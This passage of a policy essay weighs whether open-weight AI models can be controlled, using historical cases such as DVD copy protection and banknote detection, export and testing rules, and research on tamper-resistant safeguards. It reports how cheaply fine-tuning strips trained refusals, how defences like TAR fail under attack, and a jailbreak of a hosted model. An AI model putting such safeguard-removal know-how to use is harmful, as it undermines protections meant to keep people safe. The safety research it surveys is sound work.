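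Buyers could also get around the limit by linking slower computers together, because each part was legal to export. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), congressional auditors reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told them that people in China and India knew how to do this, though running a cluster was harder than building one. The auditors called the whole control system ineffective.

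The government could ask for a computer back, an option it would not have with model weights. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe 16 IBM machines that reportedly reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in breach of the rules. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a civilian computing centre. A Sun computer that turned up at a Chinese military institute in 1997 went back to the United States the same year.

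Export controls on computers lasted because officials kept raising the performance limits. They did so quickly enough that GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis to justify the jump to 190,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a newer measure, and the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised the limit again. By then the rules covered large systems and had little to do with home computers.

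### Copy protection on DVDs

Film studios began selling DVDs in early 1997. They encrypted the films with a system called CSS, and a player needed secret keys to unscramble a disc. The studios had the keys licensed to hundreds of manufacturers, who promised to keep them secret and to build players that could show a film but not copy it.

According to the Southern District of New York's trial ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player in September 1999 and found the method and keys for decrypting CSS, the scrambling system that protected films on DVD. They wrote DeCSS, a program that saved an unscrambled copy of a film on a computer. CSS had lasted about two and a half years. The keys could leak from any licensed product, and one leak was enough to defeat the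 system because the studios couldn't change the discs people had already bought. Within months, hundreds of websites claimed to offer DeCSS.

The studios could still sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids breaking such locks and supplying tools designed mainly for breaking them. They sent letters to many of the sites, and a number of them refused to remove DeCSS, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Universal v. Corley* (2001). The studios sued in January 2000, and the case went to trial against Eric Corley, who had posted the program on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*.

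Corley argued that a court order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him, but he reasoned by analogy that a court can stop someone from burning a pasture even when a wildfire is already heading towards it. He also thought that accepting Corley's argument would reward people for getting others to spread a forbidden program, since they could then claim that an order against them was futile. He ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and linking to copies of it. Kaplan accepted that code is partly speech but held that the government could still regulate what code does, and the appeal court upheld his order in November 2001.

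A Norwegian appeal court acquitted Johansen on 22 December 2003, as Rieber-Mohn (2004) explains in *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*. Johansen had bought his films legally, and Norwegian law let him copy them for private use. The court accepted that other people might use DeCSS unlawfully, but that wasn't enough to convict him as long as the program also had a lawful use. In New York, by contrast, publishing the program was illegal.

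The American ban worked better against companies than against individuals. In 2004 a court stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed later that year. Someone at home could still find a free program that did the same thing. The ban also restricted people who never pirated anything. Kaplan acknowledged that the ban could keep a film scholar without technical skills from copying short clips, even where copyright law allowed it.

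### Banknote detection

Colour copiers and home printers made counterfeiting easier, and central banks responded by getting the machines to recognise banknotes. Many carry a pattern of small circles called the EURion constellation. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, found that the colour copier he tested would not copy anything with this pattern but would copy a note without it.

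A newer system to combat banknote counterfeiting covers home computers. The G10 central banks authorised work on it in May 2000. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* announced in March 2004 that several leading hardware and software companies had adopted it voluntarily. Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) describes its spread to Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, and home printers and scanners.

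The central banks keep the method secret, and even Adobe didn't get the source code, so Murdoch tested the software by automatically generating images and checking which ones it rejected. The software opened one image from a £10 note that contained every known instance of the circles, but blocked it when he added a single column of pixels. It still blocked the image after he blanked out the circles, so it was evidently detecting something else. Murdoch never got it to block a picture that wasn't a banknote, though it did miss altered banknotes. This was at least partly deliberate, since Adobe had rejected earlier versions for raising too many false alarms.

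As a result, ordinary users hardly notice the control. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it doesn't noticeably affect performance or track users. People with a legitimate reason to reproduce a banknote can ask the central bank for an image. However, Murdoch judged that someone with the right skills could probably bypass the detector without much trouble, and the free image editor GIMP doesn't include it.

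Banknote detection in consumer devices has lasted for more than twenty years. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which is behind it, grew from 27 central banks and note printers in 2004 to 36, according to its *About CBCDG*. It is much less clear whether detection has reduced counterfeiting. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) attributes about $29.2 million of the counterfeit money passed in the United States in fiscal 2005 to inkjet printing, mostly by hobbyists and petty criminals. Copiers and laser printers accounted for about $2.2 million. Copiers had included detection for longer, which might explain some of the difference, but inkjet printers were also cheap and in millions of homes.

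A simple obstacle might have stopped many of the people who made these notes. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes "opportunists", typically young adults working alone with home office equipment, and links them to the largest increase in fake $20 notes. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 counterfeits withdrawn in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether detection software kept counterfeiting low. The bank doesn't credit the software, and euro notes also have features that people can check by touch and by tilting them.

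### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid miners for performing a particular calculation very fast. Nvidia wanted gamers to get the cards and miners to buy a separate product. On 18 February it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the Ethereum calculation and run it at about half speed. The chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) checked one another, so a user couldn't simply delete the limit from the driver.

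Within a month, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines. It withdrew the driver, but people had already saved copies. In May 2021 it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards. Developers of mining software looked for ways around it, and by August one program, NBMiner, had recovered about 70% of the full mining speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit completely on most of the cards.

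Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining lasted about fifteen months from the first card that had it, or a year from its wider release. Its defeat mattered for only four months, because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Gamers lost almost nothing from the limiter unless they also mined, and many were glad of it. Miners wanted it gone, and the work of a few programmers let all of them bypass it.

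### DJI's flight limits

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the consumer drones sold worldwide, began putting flight limits into its software in 2013. The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a map of airports and other sensitive places. It wouldn't take off in the most restricted areas, and if it approached one in flight, it stopped at the edge. Pilots with permission to fly there could ask DJI to unlock the area.

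By 2017 some owners of DJI drones were sharing ways to switch off the built-in limits on where the drones could fly, and DJI was issuing updates to stop them. The limits stayed in place in the United States until DJI itself dropped them, announcing on 13 January 2025 that its app would instead show a warning that the pilot could dismiss. The company argued that this matched the approach of the Federal Aviation Administration, which had never required drone makers to build in such limits and held pilots responsible for where they flew. DJI had made similar changes in several European countries a year earlier.

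The US Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their location and the operator's position, so the police have some chance of finding a person who flies where they shouldn't. A model running on a home computer broadcasts no comparable signal.

Four days before the announcement, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and damaged its wing. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and argued that automatic limits had contributed significantly to aviation safety. The limits had lasted more than eleven years, a good record given that owners had known how to defeat them for about seven of those years. Most pilots apparently never tried to. But DJI had introduced the limits voluntarily and could remove them just as easily.

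### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the group to remove them because posting them might count as exporting weapons without a licence, under the same rules that had once covered encryption software. The group complied, but copies stayed up on file-sharing sites, so in less than a week the control had failed to keep the files from the public.

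The litigation took much longer. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 an appeal court declined to suspend the rules during the case. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan on 31 July 2018. In 2020 the government moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post a gun file online if the file is ready to run on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Another appeal court ruled in April 2021 that the change could go ahead. Meanwhile the designs improved. The FGC-9, which appeared in 2020, is a semi-automatic gun that people can build without any commercially made gun parts.

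In early 2026, politicians in Washington State, New York and California proposed bills that would require manufacturers of 3D printers to build in software that checks each design and blocks those for guns or gun parts. The idea resembles banknote detection, but guns and their parts are much harder to recognise. A central bank designs its own notes and can print a pattern on them for machines to find. Gun designers have good reason to avoid such a pattern, and they can change the outside of a part without affecting how it works. Many gun parts are also simple tubes, pins or blocks that could belong to something else.

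A strict detector would block harmless objects, and a lenient one would miss guns. Manufacturers would have trouble enforcing either, because many 3D printers run open-source firmware that their owners can replace, and hobbyists build whole printers from parts. These bills are too recent to show what such a law would achieve. It might stop a teenager with a first printer from making a gun, which may have some value, but it wouldn't stop the people who designed the FGC-9.

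### What the lasting controls had in common

| Control | What it acts on | Number of makers | Does one published break defeat it everywhere? | Do ordinary users want it gone? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer export limits | Sales of machines above a set speed | Few at first, then many | No break needed, since faster chips and clusters were enough | Buyers abroad and computer makers did | Usually months to a few years before officials raised the limit |
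| DVD copy protection | Playing and copying discs | Hundreds | Yes | Some did, to make copies or use other players | About two and a half years |
| Banknote detection | Images of banknotes | A fairly small number of large firms | No, products differ, but programs without it are easy to get | Hardly anyone | More than 20 years |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | One type of calculation | One chip maker | Yes, for most of the cards | No, but miners did | About 15 months |
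| DJI's flight limits | Where a drone can fly | One dominant firm | Partly, since methods depended on the drone and its software | Some, especially professional pilots | More than 11 years, until DJI dropped them |
| Gun files | Posting files online, or printing them under the 2026 bills | Many designers and printer makers | Yes, anyone can copy a file | Most don't print guns but would mind false alarms | Days |

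Controls held best where the target was narrow and easy to recognise, few companies had to cooperate, and ordinary users lost little. Banknote detection meets these conditions closely. DJI's limits meet them fairly well, since a map reference is a very precise target, although the limits obstructed some people's legitimate work. The controls on gun files met none of the conditions and failed almost immediately.

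Nvidia's limiter doesn't fit this pattern well. It had an exact target, a single maker and customers who mostly approved of it, yet it lasted little more than a year. Money probably explains much of the difference. A miner who downloaded the NiceHash software earned more from that day on and broke no law. A counterfeiter who gets past the detector in Photoshop still has to print a convincing note, hand it to a cashier and risk prison. The detector can be weak because it is only one of several obstacles, whereas nothing else backed up Nvidia's limiter.

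This pattern supports only tentative conclusions. The six cases are not a random sample. They are well known because people fought over them, and a control that works quietly for decades produces few lawsuits or audits, so the selection probably makes controls look weaker than they are. With only six cases and four or five possible explanations, it is also easy to find a combination that seems to fit. How long a control lasted is also a poor measure of how much harm it prevented. DJI's limits may have prevented more harm in their eleven years than banknote detection has in twenty, or less.

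With that caution, local inference meets few of the conditions. The misuse that a control would need to block is usually broad and hard to recognise. Many banknotes carry a pattern of circles that devices can detect, but nothing in a request for an exploit distinguishes a criminal from a hired security tester. Sexual images of children are a more promising target, because blocking them would affect hardly any legitimate users. But a detector would have to recognise new images as well as copies of known ones.

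Only a handful of companies publish the strongest open weights, and a few design most of the chips, which is one reason some people want to put controls there. But much of the software that runs models at home is open-source. A secret detector like the central banks' wouldn't stay secret in open-source code, and users could remove it or switch to a version without it, much as they can use GIMP instead of Photoshop.

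A control that inspected requests to local models would also take more from users than the block on copying banknotes does, because many people run models at home for privacy or for help that hosted services refuse to give. Once someone uploads a copy of a model without refusals, everyone else can use it, just as miners could all use the NiceHash software. Ransomware gangs, like miners, make money from a tool that works, although the gangs also risk arrest.

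In these respects, a restriction built into published weights looks more like DVD copy protection than banknote detection. The DVD case also suggests that a ban on tools for removing such restrictions could keep the tools out of commercial products, even if it did little to stop free copies.

A legal limit on how capable a home model may be would be more like the old export rules. It would need constant revision as models improved, and each time regulators would have to choose between raising the limit and trying to hold back something people could already get. In 1999, the industry already found the 180-day wait before a new computer limit took effect too long. Open-weight models now trail closed ones at hacking by roughly five months, which is shorter than that wait.

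## Whether governments can stop weights from being published

A limit on models people run at home comes late, because the weights are already on their disks. A government can instead act while the developer still has the only copy, either by using export law, which requires a licence before certain things leave the country, or by asking for safety tests before release.

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

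American export rules cover information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send technical data abroad, or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export". But the rules exempt anything "published", meaning available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough to qualify. So a developer could need a licence to send its weights to one company in Shanghai, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

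The government could try to narrow this exemption for weights, as it has already done for files that a 3D printer can turn into a gun. A court might then have to decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends putting First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule on model weights that deliberately excluded open ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence to export their weights anywhere in the world. China and Russia could not get them at all. Elsewhere, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies based in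 a group of favoured countries could store the weights, in data centres that met strict security standards.

The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open weights exceeded the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. DeepSeek published R1 a week later. The rule may even have encouraged publication, because it also applied to foreign models trained on American-controlled hardware unless their developers made the weights public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes this exception as an "escape hatch" for countries that wanted to avoid American control.

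Nobody found out how well the rule worked. The Trump administration began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, as Gomes notes.

The rule's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would probably have missed today's strongest open models even without the exemption. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each weight used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion weights per token, so Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers who publish a figure usually report tens of trillions. The estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, but that would have to add an enormous amount of computation to reach 10²⁶ operations.

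### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without writing a general rule. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not check nationality.

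The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be the Amazon researchers' way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every developer. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress has set out in law.

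Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its later tests support the complaint. Anthropic reports that every model it tried could write the one exploit in the Amazon report, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could do with a Chinese one at home. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model.

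The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

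Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to test future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of the four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on that criterion.

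Officials didn't always need a formal order. DW reports that they asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June order an escalation and told developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

The episode left open the legal question of whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the server. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over the internet is not in itself an export.

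### Where export controls can still work

A letter issued under export law shut down two hosted models in an evening, but it would have had no effect on a model that people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that because developers lose control of a model once they publish it, export controls can reduce the risk only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

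Access to hosted models is evidently one such point, although the June order was a crude way to use it. Another is the transfer of unpublished weights to a buyer or a partner abroad. Requiring a licence for these transfers lets the government intervene before a copy leaves, and gives the developer a reason to guard the weights. The government can also restrict the chips and cloud services that foreign developers need for training. This may delay the models they could publish, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

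Publication is the worst place to apply export law. Just Security points out that a licence requirement for open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, and a model with such checks is no longer open. The requirement would also do little about misuse at home, because export rules are about foreigners and wouldn't cover an American who downloads an American model to write ransomware.

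### Tests before release

Testing doesn't have this problem, because a model's danger doesn't depend on who downloads it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House announced on 3 August that the details were final but did not publish them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the White House also withheld the testing metrics and the starting date.

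Officials showed the framework to large AI companies the next day, and its contents leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government for testing, and that companies and officials might disagree about which models those were. It adds that an exempt open-weight model might still face review later if its abilities jumped.

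The exemption looks backwards on safety grounds, because open-weight developers, unlike companies that host their models, can't act on a test that comes after release. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 because it had the weights, but by then they were public. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues against excusing them from requirements to reduce risk. The best defence of the exemption is probably that American open models trail the frontier by about half a year, so testing them would rarely reveal an ability the government hadn't already seen.

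The White House may have changed its mind. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that officials were preparing to include open-weight models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. If "frontier-level" means matching the best closed models of the day, an open model that is always five months behind will never qualify, however dangerous it becomes. GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier in August but still built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April. It would be better to include open models once they reach a fixed level of ability.

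Outsiders can't check which version the government adopted. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was not public. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got, so those whose models were in question knew the least about the rules. As of early December 2026, testing is still voluntary, and no federal law requires developers to pass a test before publishing weights.

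Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would let the US government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court, which would avoid one of the faults that the *Bernstein* judges found in the encryption rules. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests, and had published no text by mid-September. The bill would cover only the most advanced models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that have them, and all three host their best models rather than publish the weights, so the bill might never apply to an open-weight developer.

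The European Union's AI Act is already binding. It excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, though Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. On the same estimate as before, GLM-5.2 would cross the threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens, so it could fall on either side. The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the serious risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

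EU rules let a developer publish a model without prior approval. The Commission can fine the developer afterwards or order it to withdraw the model, which for open weights means removing the download page. Legally, a Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. It can try to opt out, as Tencent has by publishing models under licences that don't cover the EU, Britain or South Korea, but anyone there can still download the files.

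### What two weeks bought for GLM-5.3

A developer can stage a release without any government telling it to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends tiered release as part of a middle path between open and closed models. Z.ai did a short version of this when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks.

In the meantime, security partners could use the model, which gave them a head start on attackers who would soon have it too. Z.ai also opened a site for disclosing vulnerabilities and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. That total covers all of the company's models, so it can't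 all be attributed to the delay.

After a flaw is found, someone also has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days before they publish a flaw, while Z.ai gave everyone 14. A well-staffed bank could make some use of that time, but a hospital with one overworked administrator probably couldn't, and the hospital was unlikely to be among the partners anyway.

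The delay was least useful for its other stated purpose, strengthening the safeguards. Anthropic's researchers still bypassed the safeguards with simple techniques, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model after release.

A fixed date did help people outside the programme by warning them. During those two weeks, Brockman published a post that urged companies to scan their systems and said when to expect the weights. Defenders had already had several months to prepare because of Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3's delay added only a little time. If an open-weight developer ever reaches a dangerous ability first, defenders might have only two weeks to prepare.

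### When the weights come from another country

If the United States banned the publication of all capable American weights tomorrow, anyone who wanted to run the most capable open-weight model without supervision could still do so. That model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

Many others would lose something, and Just Security and Brookings both expect that they would turn to Chinese models instead. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to Huawei's sale of telephone networks abroad: China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and ends up with customers who depend on it. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, had warned in *Geopolitical Considerations* that restricting American weights could have unpredictable effects on other countries.

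The US government has few good ways to stop weights from entering the country, and export law regulates only what leaves. The Commerce Department can ban foreign software as a security threat, and in 2024 it banned the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky, partly by cutting off its updates. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model works just as well without them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that copied American models. Sanctions could keep American businesses from dealing with the Chinese company Moonshot, but they would be much harder to apply to a copy of its model on somebody's laptop.

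By November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes it as an attempt to discourage the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The plan might embarrass a company like Airbnb, which says its few Chinese models run only through approved American providers, but it would not affect publication or home use. It would also come late, since the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. A US government website had also used a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

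The usual reply is that very few companies can train such models, so a government doesn't have to police the whole internet. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that only a small number of firms had models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to CEPA's *Curbing Code*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adds that China still can't make frontier chips on the scale it wants and depends on cloud computing abroad. On this view, only a small number of parties must agree, including the heads of a few Chinese laboratories and, above all, the Chinese government.

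Beijing may have its own reasons to agree. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft export controls it announced in October 2026 as signalling a possible shift in its long support for open weights. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits also suggest that Chinese developers take some of the danger seriously, or at least want to seem to. But Moonshot still published the model's weights in early November, after Beijing announced the draft.

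If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, Ergo would become the strongest new open model, and the lag on Raschka's index would grow only from about three months to about six. The added delay might be larger for hacking, where Chinese models have had special training. Weights already published would stay in circulation. For a longer delay, both governments would have to keep their developers from publishing, as would any other country with a capable developer.

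The list of such countries will probably get longer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frontier developers increasingly improve their models through better methods, not just more computing power, and that chip controls limited DeepSeek's resources but didn't stop it from building competitive models. If training costs fall by a factor of three each year, roughly the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for running models, a model that costs $90 million to train today will cost $10 million in two years. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind them unless their own governments joined it.

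## Whether restrictions built into the weights survive

If governments can't stop developers from publishing capable weights, restrictions built into those weights matter more, because they go wherever the model goes. The usual restriction is the trained refusal, which is so easy to remove that researchers have spent several years looking for something more durable.

### Why a trained refusal is shallow

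A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In a much later stage, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, using far fewer examples. This later training only has to change how the model responds to questions about exploits or viruses, not erase its knowledge of them, and a small change to the weights is enough for that.

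*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and co-authors, who called the effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that stay much as they were. Further training can restore those abilities quickly because the model doesn't need to relearn them.

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals cheaply. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic put the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $4,400, or $1,200 for an experienced team. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. UK AISI, which unlike Anthropic sells no models, also calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for people who have the weights.

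Even an unaltered copy of a model may not refuse every task that could be misused. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, and publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, with no malicious purpose stated, it never refused. Z.ai could have trained it to refuse those tasks too, but it would then have turned away security testers as well.

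Owners can also weaken refusals by accident. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material undid a model's safeguards. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may unintentionally make it more willing to answer dangerous questions.

### Training against tampering

One response is to make refusals harder to train away. Some defences work while a customer fine-tunes a model, and others repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that both need a company in control of the fine-tuning. Only a defence that the developer finishes before release can protect a downloaded copy.

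Tamirisa and co-authors proposed one of the best-known defences of this type, TAR, in 2024. Ordinary safety training improves how a model behaves on the day of release, while TAR is meant to improve how it behaves after somebody has tampered with it. In each round, the training program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might. It measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original so that the same tampering would achieve less. If θ stands for the original weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training tries, roughly, to minimise

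H(A(θ)) + λE(θ)

Here H measures harmfulness, E measures errors on ordinary tasks, and λ sets the weight given to those tasks. Without the second term, training could succeed by producing a model useless for everything.

TAR takes a lot of compute because every training round includes a simulated attack. It also prepares the model only for attacks that the developer thought of and had enough compute to simulate, but a real attacker may train for longer or use a different method.

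Qi and co-authors retested TAR later in 2024, and another group did so in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the results as showing that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. They left it out of their own experiments because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use.

Other defences show the same pattern as TAR. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. Hossain and colleagues write that the best defences last several hundred steps when other people attack them. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the people who propose a defence also choose which attacks to try on it, and they have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for one that works.

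For each model and each of nine types of tampering, TamperBench tests 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result among those where the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. This limit excludes models that agree to every request but are too damaged to give useful help.

Hossain and colleagues ran this test on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five had extra defences, including TAR, and were the versions published by the defences' own inventors, so poor reimplementation can't explain their results. All 21 models lost their safeguards to at least one type of tampering. Hossain and colleagues also found that a developer's ordinary later training had opposite effects on how easy Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were to tamper with.

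### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the wrapper problem by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. They worked with biology, using facts about biological weapons that are not dangerous in themselves as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a long list, which they had a language model compile from about 24,000 documents on the target subject. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier screens the rest and discards those it rates too close to the target subject. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, which was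 8% to 9% of the total.

They then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on all of it. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. They first tested the models' knowledge of the target subject with a public multiple-choice test, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on subjects outside biology didn't fall.

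The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly broke one of those other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

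The attack ran for ten thousand steps, more than any earlier study in the comparison, but took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3, that comes to about $70. For $4,400 an attacker could train a model of this size for roughly 65 times as long, which the experiment didn't test. It shows that restoring the knowledge costs more than $70, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

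Filtering also can't keep out facts that reach the model after training. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. This matters for local models because many can use a search tool to find such text themselves.

Circuit breaking, later training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts. It works well alongside filtering because each covers a weakness of the other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the abstracts.

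The failure with supplied text is a little less worrying than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, so on this test the model gave its user almost nothing that the abstract didn't. It would be much more serious if a model could read dozens of papers that its user couldn't follow and turn them into a workable plan. A frontier model is much more likely to be capable of that than one with 6.9 billion weights, which is too weak to be used to test whether filtering would prevent it.

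The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, because they thought false information might be harder to correct than missing information. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even the false text exposed the models to enough biology to improve their guesses.

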